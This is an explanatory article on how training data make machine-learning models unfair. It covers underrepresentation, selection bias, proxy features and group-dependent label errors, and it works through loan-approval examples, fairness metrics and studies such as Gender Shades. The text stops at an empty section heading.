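# How Training Data Make Models Unfair: Provenance, Label Quality and Hidden Proxies for Sensitive Attributes

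## How can data make a model unfair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score, sort or select people do so fairly. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program uses past examples (the training data) to derive a rule for making predictions, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. Banks use the resulting models to help decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to rank job applicants. A model can be right about most people and still be repeatedly wrong about one group of them.

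A model can be unfair because of its training data, how engineers built it, or how an institution uses it. The data may include too few records about a group. The answers in those records may be wrong, or may measure something other than what matters. The data may describe conditions that no longer hold. They may also reveal a person's race or sex even after someone has deleted the column that stated it.

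### From a population of borrowers to a trained model

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) explain how a model is made, using the example of a loan-approval system that predicts which applicants will repay. The example is useful because nearly every step involves a choice that somebody could have made differently.

The lender first chooses a population, such as everyone in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. Nobody has records on all of those people, so the lender works from a sample, which can contain too little data about some groups. Repayment records exist only for people who got a loan. If loan officers spent years turning away applicants from one part of town, the files hold few borrowers from there, however many now apply. This is usually called underrepresentation, which means that a group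 makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the population the model serves. Even a perfectly proportionate sample can contain too little data about a small group for the model to learn much about it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom pregnant people might make up 5 per cent.

A sample can also be out of date. Loans from fifteen years ago reflect the jobs, rents and interest rates of the time, and the link between, say, working in retail and missing payments may have weakened since. Suresh and Guttag classify this as poor representation (data from Boston thirty years ago do not represent Boston today). It should be treated separately, though, because collecting more records from the same years does not fix it.

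Features are the pieces of information that the model receives about each person, such as income, occupation, existing debts and number of credit cards. A lender could also record sensitive attributes, also called protected attributes, such as race, sex, age or disability, which should not put a person at a disadvantage. If the lender leaves these out, the model may still be able to infer them from other features. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is nearly useless for guessing someone's gender, but a browsing history contains many, which together make a fairly accurate guess possible. In a loan file, postcode, employer and shopping habits might similarly make it possible to guess a person's race.

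Finally, each record needs a label, the answer that the model learns to predict. For the lender, the label is "repaid" (the positive label) or "did not repay". A label error occurs when the recorded label differs from the true value, as when a clerk enters a default that never happened. The label can also be badly chosen, even if every record is accurate. No one can observe creditworthiness, so the lender must use a measurable substitute, such as a credit score or twelve months of punctual payments, which may track creditworthiness better in one group than in another. Either problem is called label bias when it systematically works against one group.

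A model trained on past human decisions can learn the biases in them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that developed a program in the 1980s to help sort its applications. The training examples were admission files from earlier years and the staff's decisions on them. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so.

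The lender then trains the model on these features and labels. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration, 600 of 1,000 records might go to training, 100 to choosing between versions of the model and 300 to a final test. The model typically outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the lender turns into a decision by picking a threshold. Because the test records come from the same collection as the rest, labels that are wrong for one group in training are also wrong in the test, and the model does well on the test by reproducing the errors.

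Different defects in the data need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. A co-worker has trained a model on résumés and human ratings to pick lab technicians, and finds that it rarely rates women as suitable. Adding more records of women and retraining doesn't help, because the new records carry the same kind of rating as the old ones. In the paper's notation, *t* is the process that turns the quality of interest, *Y*, into a recorded label, *Y′*, and *s* is the procedure that draws the sample. Collecting more data changes *s*, so it doesn't fix a problem in *t*.

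### Two meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has two different meanings in the literature. Suresh and Guttag use it for a measurement that stands in for something that can't be measured directly, such as arrests for crime or a credit score for creditworthiness. In much writing on discrimination, it means a seemingly neutral input that reveals group membership.

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission an example of the kind of unfairness that concerns discrimination lawyers. A company called Evolv had built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave, and one of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up, so distance could also indicate race. Evolv dropped it, even though it was measured correctly and did predict departures. Barocas and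 Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it anyway.

From here on, "proxy" and "proxy feature" mean only an input that carries information about a sensitive attribute, alone or together with other inputs. A "stand-in target" is a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. A lender's model that predicts credit scores from postcodes has a stand-in target, and quite possibly a proxy for race as well.

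### Where the categories came from

In *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Birhane (2026) traces concern about such bias to Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerise banking in the early 1950s and described how computerisation let large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which appears only in use. They define a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, a condition that later writers often drop. Under this definition, random errors do not count as bias, and neither do systematic errors that lead to no unfair outcome.

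In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a study of data mining and American employment law published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2014) argued that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers from its data. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's summary of their scheme, discrimination can enter unintentionally through the definition of the target, the labelling of examples, the collection of examples, the choice of features, and proxies. Their testimony sorts these problems into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". Of the four defects, scarce, mislabelled and outdated data belong to the first group, because they make a model wrong about some people. A proxy can belong to the second, because it can put a group at a disadvantage even when the model is right on average, by picking up real differences in how common the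 quality an employer or lender wants is across groups.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an early draft, lists six sources of harm between data collection and use; the final version of the paper lists seven. Two of them, representation bias and measurement bias, cover shortages of data, old data and bad labels. Other sources have nothing to do with defective records. Deployment bias, for instance, arises when people use a model for a task it was not built for, as when a judge uses a tool for predicting future crime to set the length of a sentence. Historical bias is harder to classify, because it arises even when the data are perfectly measured and sampled, if the world they describe is unequal. In 2018, 5 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search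 for "CEO" should reflect that. Checking the accuracy of the data cannot answer their question. Birhane reports a broader complaint, that the slogan "bias in, bias out" blames data alone and draws attention away from the institutions that choose to use the models.

### Measuring a gap between groups

*Group Fairness Metrics*, a course text by Hilde Weerts, describes the standard way to look for unequal treatment, which is to compute the same statistic for each group and compare the results. Suppose that the lender's model has judged 100 applicants from each of two groups and that we know every applicant's true label, though in practice we never quite do.

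| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 48 | 24 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 12 | 6 |
| All approvals | 60 | 30 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It is 60 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model approves, which is 48 of 60 (80 per cent) in group A and 24 of 40 (60 per cent) in group B. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the model approves, which is 12 of 40 (30 per cent) in group A and 6 of 60 (10 per cent) in group B.

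Two gaps follow. Write *Ŷ* = 1 for an approval, *Y* = 1 for a true repayer and *G* for the group.

- Demographic parity gap: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B) = 60% − 30% = 30 percentage points.
- Equal opportunity gap: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B) = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points.

The demographic parity gap compares everyone in the two groups, while the equal opportunity gap compares only those who would repay. Equalized odds is a stricter criterion that requires both the true and false positive rates to match. This model doesn't meet it, because each rate differs by 20 points between the groups.

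The equal opportunity gap depends on labels, so if the lender's records of who repaid are wrong for group B, the gap it calculates will be wrong too. The demographic parity gap needs no labels, which is an advantage when nobody trusts them. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, however, a lender could close this gap by approving qualified people in one group and random people in the other.

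### Why the criteria conflict

People in group B who would repay have a clear grievance, because the model refuses 40 per cent of them but only 20 per cent of such people in group A. The lender can reply that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups. Of the 60 people it approved in group A, 48 will repay, and of the 30 in group B, 24 will, which is 80 per cent in each case. This property is called predictive parity. The equivalent for scores is calibration within groups, which requires that 80 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 turn out positive in each group, and likewise for every other score.

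The same argument took place in public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news outlet ProPublica correctly found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But it was also true that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

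Could the lender satisfy everyone? Let it adjust the model so that group B gets group A's error rates, 80 per cent true positives and 30 per cent false positives. It now approves 32 of the 40 repayers in group B and 18 of the 60 defaulters, 50 people in all, of whom only 64 per cent will repay. The grievance has gone, and so has the lender's answer to it. The arithmetic is general. If *p* is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

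share of approved people who repay = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

If TPR and FPR are equal across groups but *p* differs, the formula gives each group a different result. The exception is an FPR of zero, where everyone approved repays. Even then, refused applicants' chance of repaying differs between the groups unless the model also approves every repayer. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published the general result that, when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can have equal error rates and also make its decisions equally reliable for both groups.

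Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The share of a group that the model approves equals FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR), where *p* is the group's base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model does no better than chance. After the lender's adjustment, the approval rates still differ by 10 percentage points. Even a perfect model, approving exactly the 60 and the 40 who would repay, would have a gap of 20 points.

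Philosophers disagree about how to choose between conflicting statistical criteria of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brian Hedden's view that fairness requires only one of them, calibration within groups, because without it the same score would be different evidence for different people. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group to which those same people belong. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone focus on accuracy instead, and call a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Suresh and Guttag note that the choice also depends on the setting, since predictions independent of sex may make sense in hiring but be a mistake in medicine, where sex can affect what a symptom means. In *Escaping the Impossibility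 of Fairness*, Green (2021) treats the conflict as a reason to move from a "formal" to a "substantive" idea of fairness rather than keep searching for the right formula.

A gap on any measure is evidence that still needs interpreting. It may be noise, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that audits of small groups often flag violations that are mostly chance. If the lender's 200 applicants are a random sample, the 95 per cent interval around the 20-point equal opportunity gap runs from about 2 to 38 points. With only 10 repayers in group B, the same gap would be compatible with no difference. A gap may also reflect a feature that is legitimately relevant to the task, such as income for a loan, though the table cannot show whether the difference in income results from past injustice. A gap is also not unlawful in itself. Barocas and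 Selbst explain that in American employment law a disparity opens a case, and the employer may then defend the practice as a business necessity.

Equal approval rates across groups don't prove that a model is fair. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the approval rates even though the model still applies a different logic to that group than to everyone else.

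## When does a shortage of data about a group harm that group?

Suppose a lender has 1,000 records from group A and 10 from group B, and 60 per cent of people in each group repay. The lender's estimate of the repayment rate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points for group A and about 15 for group B. (The formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of records.) This estimation error can go in either direction, so one lender's ten records may make group B look riskier than it is and another's may make it look safer. The error shrinks as records of group B accumulate.

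A shortage of data about a group can also hurt that group when the lender trains one model for everyone and the groups follow different patterns. Suppose freelancers in group A repay 20 percentage points less often than employees, while freelancers in group B repay 20 points more often. Freelancing is equally common in both groups, and 900 of 1,000 records come from group A. A model with no other feature will estimate the effect of freelancing as 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 20 = −16 points, which is nearly right for group A and badly wrong for group B. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would still give −16. Equal numbers from the two groups would give zero, which is wrong for both. The lender would do better to find a feature that explains why the freelancers differ, such as how regular their income is.

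The lender could instead let the model estimate a separate pattern for each group, but then estimation error returns, because only group B's records carry information about group B's pattern. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a simple case in which two groups share the same link between features and outcome but have different baselines. All *n* records help to estimate the *d* shared weights, so that part of the error falls roughly as *d*/*n*. Only a group's own *n_g* records help to estimate its baseline, which adds an error proportional to 1/*n_g*. In the paper's experiments, adding group membership to the features sometimes increased the model's loss on a scarce group.

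### What one more record is worth

From this idea Rolf and colleagues build a general scaling law for the error on group *g*:

error ≈ σ_g² × *n_g*^(−*p*) + τ_g² × *n*^(−*q*) + δ_g

The σ term depends on the group's own records, and the τ term depends on all groups' records. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly each term falls as records are added, and δ is the error that remains however much data the lender collects. The following example uses invented values for both groups: σ² = τ² = 1, *p* = *q* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

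| Training records | Error for group A | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 from A, 100 from B | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 300 more from A | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 300 more from B | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| 9,800 more from B | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Adding 300 records from group B removes nearly a third of that group's errors, while adding 300 from group A barely helps either group. Rolf and colleagues also prove that when σ and the exponents are the same for all groups, a developer who cares only about average error should still give small groups a larger share of the data than they have of the population. The best share is proportional to γ^(1/(*p*+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. With *p* = 0.5, a group that makes up 10 per cent of applicants should supply about 19 per cent of the records.

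Real groups differ a great deal in how much their own data help. Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets by training models on many subsets of each. For animals in a set of small photographs, *p* was 0.47, so halving the error takes a little over four times as many animal pictures. For patients aged 55 and over in a collection of skin-lesion images, *p* was 0.20, so halving the error would take 32 times as many images of those patients. Images of patients under 55 hardly helped the older group, though they did help patients under 55.

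These fits are too unstable to rely on when deciding how much data to collect from each group. In one test, Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, fitted the law and used it to choose the mix for a larger set. Averaged over ten trials, the chosen mix produced better results for the worse-off genre than equal shares or population shares did. But the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent, depending on which reviews happened to be in the pilot.

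Contrary to another of the law's assumptions, more data can make a model worse, as happened with the skin-lesion collection. One of the several studies it combines supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left that study out, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

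A developer who can't collect more data can give extra weight in training to the records from a scarce group. This helped most when the group was very scarce, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have. It made little difference in the random-forest models, which combine many decision trees. Counting a hundred records ten times each adds no new information about the group, and it magnifies whatever was unusual about those records.

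### Gender Shades and the question of cause

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Because existing test collections contained few dark-skinned women, Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the six types into "lighter" and "darker". The error rates in spring 2017 were as follows.

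| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Neither overall accuracy, between 88 and 94 per cent, nor a comparison by sex or skin type alone showed how heavily the errors fell on darker women. Poor photographs might have explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker members of parliament. There Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker women.

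All three companies soon released new versions. When researchers repeated the audit in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31 per cent of darker women. *Saving Face* (2020), which audited Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, also found the largest gaps in gender classification at the one company that had not been publicly audited on that task before, Clarifai.

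Buolamwini and Gebru could not have shown that unbalanced training data caused the errors, because the companies did not disclose their training data. The shares of lighter-skinned faces they published, 79.6% and 86.2%, describe two public test collections. The improvement after the audit suggests that training data played a part, since the companies' announcements stressed the importance of data, but the companies may have changed their algorithms too. Later writers still often treat the results as proof that unbalanced data was the cause. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, is a recent example.

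Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research, part of one of the audited companies, investigated the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They rebuilt the set of portraits and digitally lightened the skin of 212 darker women. This corrected the classification of only 5 or 9 of them, depending on the method. Hair seemed a likelier cause, because 29 of the 33 darker women whom IBM's program misclassified had short hair. Yet when the team cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers, the gap remained. They concluded that the programs rely on lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up, and that these differ between the groups.

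That conclusion doesn't rule out the training data as a cause. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that dark skin might be correlated with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data. Muthukumar and colleagues also trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which light-skinned people predominate. It was right about 97.5 per cent of lighter men and 70.5 per cent of darker women, as one would expect if a model had fitted the majority's pattern. But they didn't train the same classifier on a balanced collection, so the result can't show whether the gap came from a shortage of data or from the task being harder for some faces.

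### Changing the mix and nothing else

To find out whether a group's share of the training data matters, researchers have to vary that share and hold everything else fixed. *SynthFaces* (2026) does this only in part. It trained a face-recognition model on 500,000 racially balanced synthetic images. The model's ratio of error rates between racial groups, where 1 means parity, averaged 1.10 over five benchmarks, against 1.53 for a model trained on another dataset, Vec2Face. However, the first model was less accurate overall, and the two datasets differ in more than their racial balance. Equal numbers of images per group may also not be the right target, because a model learns much more about a group from some images of it than from others, according to *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025).

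In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's accuracy on a group changes with that group's share of the training data. They trained a baseline model on a random sample of a dataset, then trained it further on each of 11 equal-sized sets, in which the group's share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They repeated this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, skin-lesion images and online comments into groups. The slope of accuracy against share ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means a gain of 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0 to 100 per cent. In the chest X-rays, an age group's share made no difference to the model's accuracy on that group. But in the skin images, the model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on pictures from one source if the further training had included none of them.

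Alloula and colleagues tested whether extra records help a group most when it was scarce in the baseline model's training data, when the baseline model did badly on it, or when its mix of positive and negative labels was lopsided. None of these factors consistently predicted how much a group benefited. For instance, X-rays of patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the baseline model's training data, but adding more of them did not improve results for those patients.

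Alloula and colleagues propose their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and its last layer uses that list to make the prediction. If X-rays of sick men and sick women produce similar lists, a last layer trained on the men will also work for the women. If the lists differ, the last layer needs examples of both. The researchers measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two groups' lists fall in any given region. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They compare only people with the same true label.

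They also prove a theorem about yes-or-no predictions, assuming that the representation is frozen and developers retrain only the last layer. If the distance between two groups is at most ε for each label, switching from one mix of training data to another can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy moves by 1 point, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 7 points. The theorem guarantees that similar groups are insensitive to the mix, but not that dissimilar groups will suffer from a shortage.

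Experiments suggest that a group's share of the data matters more when the model represents that group differently from others. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the model had to tell odd from even. Red and green digits had nearly the same representations, and changing their shares hardly affected accuracy. Digits over five and under five were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply as its share fell. The same relation held in the real datasets, both when Alloula and colleagues retrained only the last layer and when they retrained the whole network or started from scratch (correlations between 0.33 and 0.93). Some effects were up to ten times as large when they trained more than the last layer. This matters for interpreting the results where a group's share made little difference, because the baseline model had already learned from a random sample of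 everyone, including any group left out of the further training.

The practical advice is to measure separation before spending money on balancing the data. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or race did little, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across the groups by two or three percentage points. But a group whose accuracy doesn't depend on the mix can still have the lowest accuracy, and some groups in the experiments started near the bottom and stayed there. Those groups need a remedy other than a larger share of the data. Alloula and colleagues also warn that their groupings were coarse, and that others might use the result as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised people.

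### Missing people and selected people

A dataset can include many people from a group and still misrepresent the group if those people aren't typical of it. Suppose loan officers approved only the richest applicants from group B. The files could then hold equal numbers from both groups but mislead the lender about everyone else in group B. This is selection bias, which arises when a person's chance of entering the dataset depends on something that is also related to the outcome.

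The lender can correct for the shortage using its existing files only if they include some people from the underrepresented group. Suppose half of all applicants have low incomes but only 10 per cent of the people in the files do, and the model errs on 20 per cent of low-income people and 5 per cent of others. The error rate is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 per cent in the files, but 12.5 per cent among applicants. The lender can calculate the applicants' rate from the files by giving each low-income record a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each other record a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If the files included no low-income people, there would be no records to weight up, and the lender would have to collect new ones or guess.

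Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, state the conditions formally. Every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of entering the dataset (common support), and among people who are alike on the causes of selection, those who entered must resemble those who did not. Developers seldom know all the causes, so the paper offers a worst-case estimate of a model's error in the wider population that requires only some of them. In simulations with health records from All of Us, a large American research programme, the estimate was at least as high as the true error in 97 per cent of cases, against 82 per cent for the best rival method. It was also close to the true error when Liu and colleagues applied models of high blood pressure and diabetes, trained on a single hospital's patients, to All of Us.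 People volunteer for All of Us, however, so it doesn't perfectly represent the country either. The estimate can also be too low when a hospital most needs it, that is, when some kinds of patient are nearly or entirely missing from the data.

Self-selection can skew data just as strongly. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines 600 conversations sampled from a public collection of chatbot use, the kind developers use to rank models. English made up 76.3 per cent of the conversations, though it is the language of only about 26 per cent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

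### Languages that large models barely cover

Large language models learn mostly from web text, and many languages have little of it. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the strength of 7,613 languages among their speakers with their presence online. Javanese has very little online presence despite having more than 69 million speakers, while Icelandic has a lot with only about 320,000. They put 27 per cent of languages in a class they call "invisible giants", strong in daily life but nearly absent from the web. The name overstates the finding, because a language qualifies if it is above the median for strength and below the median for online presence, and most languages have far fewer than a million speakers. The web data also date from 2023 and are not the training set of any particular model.

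Models do perform worse in such languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares results on translation, reading comprehension and other tasks, and African languages came last on average for every model. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested what three older models knew about the grammar and other features of languages. Results were among the best for English, German, French, Spanish and Mandarin, and among the worst for Wichí and Kutenai, two indigenous languages of the Americas. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits about twenty datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, and finds that claims of multilingual coverage often prove wrong when checked for a single language.

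As with the face classifiers, a gap in performance doesn't prove that a shortage of data caused it. The African report offers that explanation only as a hypothesis. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares how much usable Hausa and Fongbe text two commercial models can produce. It calls the explanation untestable for now because neither OpenAI nor Google publishes the share of each language in its training data.

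*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training runs on a public collection of text in over 400 languages, in which even Hindi and Swahili have less than 0.3 per cent as much text as English. Its scaling law, which resembles the one by Rolf and colleagues, adds up the text in a given language, the text in up to three other languages and all the remaining text, each with its own weight. A version that counted only the language's own text explained 70 per cent of the variation in how well multilingual models predicted new text. Counting the other languages raised this to 98 per cent.

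Text in other languages can therefore help, within limits, when a language has little text. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But when Longpre and colleagues trained models on two languages at once, most pairs interfered with each other to some degree, though less if they shared a script. Adding languages reduced performance less in larger models. Reusing the same text brought diminishing returns, which showed up in Hindi and Swahili because the models soon used up all the available text. Urdu and Pashto gained from none of the other languages tested, so improving models for their speakers may require more text in those two languages.

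## What happens when labels are wrong more often for one group?

As the example of the lab technicians showed, collecting more records doesn't help a group if the new labels are biased in the same way as the old ones. The harm from wrong labels depends on which records they affect.

### Types of label error

Most datasets contain some wrong labels. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) cites an average error rate of 3.4 per cent in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Researchers usually call such errors label noise and classify them by what makes an error more likely. Random errors are equally likely in every record. Class-dependent errors are more common for one true label, as when clerks record repayments as defaults more often than defaults as repayments. Group-dependent errors are more common in one group, and feature-dependent errors vary with other details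 about the person, such as whether they freelance.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a formula that covers all of these except feature-dependent errors. Let *q* be the true probability that an applicant repays, given her features and her group. Let *f* be the share of her group's true positives that the files record as negative, and *g* the share of its true negatives that they record as positive. Then

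probability that the file says "repaid" = (1 − *f*) × *q* + *g* × (1 − *q*).

If errors only turn repayments into defaults, *g* is zero and the recorded probability of repayment is (1 − *f*) times the true one. A model with plenty of data learns the recorded probability, because it is trained on the recorded labels. With *f* = 0.2, an applicant in group B whose true probability is 0.60 gets a score of 0.48, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses her. To be approved, she would need a true probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

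| Label errors | Score when the true probability is 0.60 | True probability needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Random: 20% of all labels are reversed | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Class-dependent: 20% of positives become negatives | 0.48 | 0.625 |
| Group-dependent: the same, but only in group B | A: 0.60, B: 0.48 | A: 0.50, B: 0.625 |

Random errors pull every score towards 0.5 without moving any across it, so given enough data they change no decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. They would change decisions at a cut-off of 0.8, since a true probability of 0.80 becomes a score of 0.68. Class-dependent errors raise the true probability everyone needs to reach the cut-off, which does most harm to whichever group has more people just above the old minimum. Group-dependent errors raise that minimum for one group alone. With feature-dependent errors the minimum differs from person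 to person, and no single value of *f* describes the errors.

The calculation for group B assumes that the model can identify its members, either from a column in the file or from other features. Otherwise, the model averages over both groups. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants with a given set of features, and all these applicants have a true probability of 0.60, they all score 0.588 and the lender approves them.

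### Why the usual tests miss the problem

Of 100 applicants from group B, each with a true repayment probability of 0.60, 60 would repay, but with *f* = 0.2 the lender's files show only 48 repayments. Approving all 100 would be right 60 times but appear right 48 times, while refusing them all would be right 40 times but appear right 52 times. A lender choosing between a model that approves them all and one that refuses them all would pick the worse model if it compared their accuracy on its own files, and a bigger test set would make it more confident in that choice.

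These errors distort some fairness measures more than others. The 48 recorded repayers are a random selection of the true 60, so the share of them that the model approves is a sound estimate of its true positive rate. The measured false positive rate is distorted because 12 of the 52 recorded defaulters would in fact repay, and correctly approving them counts as a mistake. If some defaulters are also recorded as repayers, the measured true positive rate is distorted too.

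### Forcing parity on biased labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness constraint could undo the damage from biased labels, even for a lender who cares only about accuracy. An equal opportunity constraint requires a model to have the same true positive rate in both groups. Training searches for the most accurate model that meets this requirement, but measures both accuracy and true positive rates on the biased labels.

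Their assumptions are strict. Group A's labels are right. Errors in group B turn positives into negatives, never the reverse, and do not depend on features. The best possible model approves the same share of each group, and is wrong about the same fraction *e* of people whatever their group or features, which means that the two base rates are equal. The supply of data is unlimited. If *r* is group B's share of the population, and no records are missing, their condition for recovering the best possible model simplifies to

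1 − 2*e* > 2 × *r* × *f* × (1 − *e*).

Let *r* = 0.25, *e* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.4. Among the people in group B whom the best model would approve, 80 per cent repay, but the files record only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent as having repaid. So without the constraint, the most accurate model on these files refuses everyone in group B. With the constraint, a model that refused all of group B would also have to refuse all of group A, where the labels are right, and would lose much of its accuracy. The left side of the inequality is 0.6 and the right side is 0.16, so training recovers the best model. If *r* = 0.5, *e* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.6, the sides are 0.40 and 0.42, and training with the constraint instead produces a model that refuses everyone in both groups.

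Equalized odds does not work here, because it also compares false positive rates, which the label errors distort. Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity too, but their counterexample involves missing records. With label errors alone, the best model still satisfies demographic parity because it approves equal shares of both groups. Sharma and Deshpande work out exactly when demographic parity succeeds. They also show that the result for equal opportunity holds when some people are harder to predict than others, as long as the best model is right about each kind of person more often than not and the base rates are still equal.

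Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, reach a much less encouraging conclusion, largely because they allow errors in both directions. In one of their theorems, the two groups are identical except that group A's labels are correct and a fixed share of group B's are flipped at random. Some of group B's recorded positives are then actually negatives, so the true positive rate measured in group B is a mixture of the model's true and false positive rates. A model that applies one rule to both groups can have the same measured true positive rate in each only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than random guessing.

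Their experiment with the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records for predicting income, shows a milder version of this. They reversed 30 per cent of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. Requiring equal true positive rates cut the model's accuracy from 91.6 to 88.3 per cent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 per cent for men. The false positive rate for men rose from 47 to 84 per cent.

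Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for the true gap that remains once a model has equal error rates on the recorded labels, but it shouldn't be used to calculate that gap. The proof assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions don't depend on the true label. This fails for any model that has learned something real, because such a model approves repayers wrongly recorded as defaulters more often than genuine defaulters. Even without the formula, if false entries make up a larger share of the recorded positives in one group than in the other, a model with equal error rates on the recorded labels will generally have unequal true error rates. A lender therefore needs to know the direction of its labelling errors before it imposes any fairness constraint.

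### Annotators and doctors

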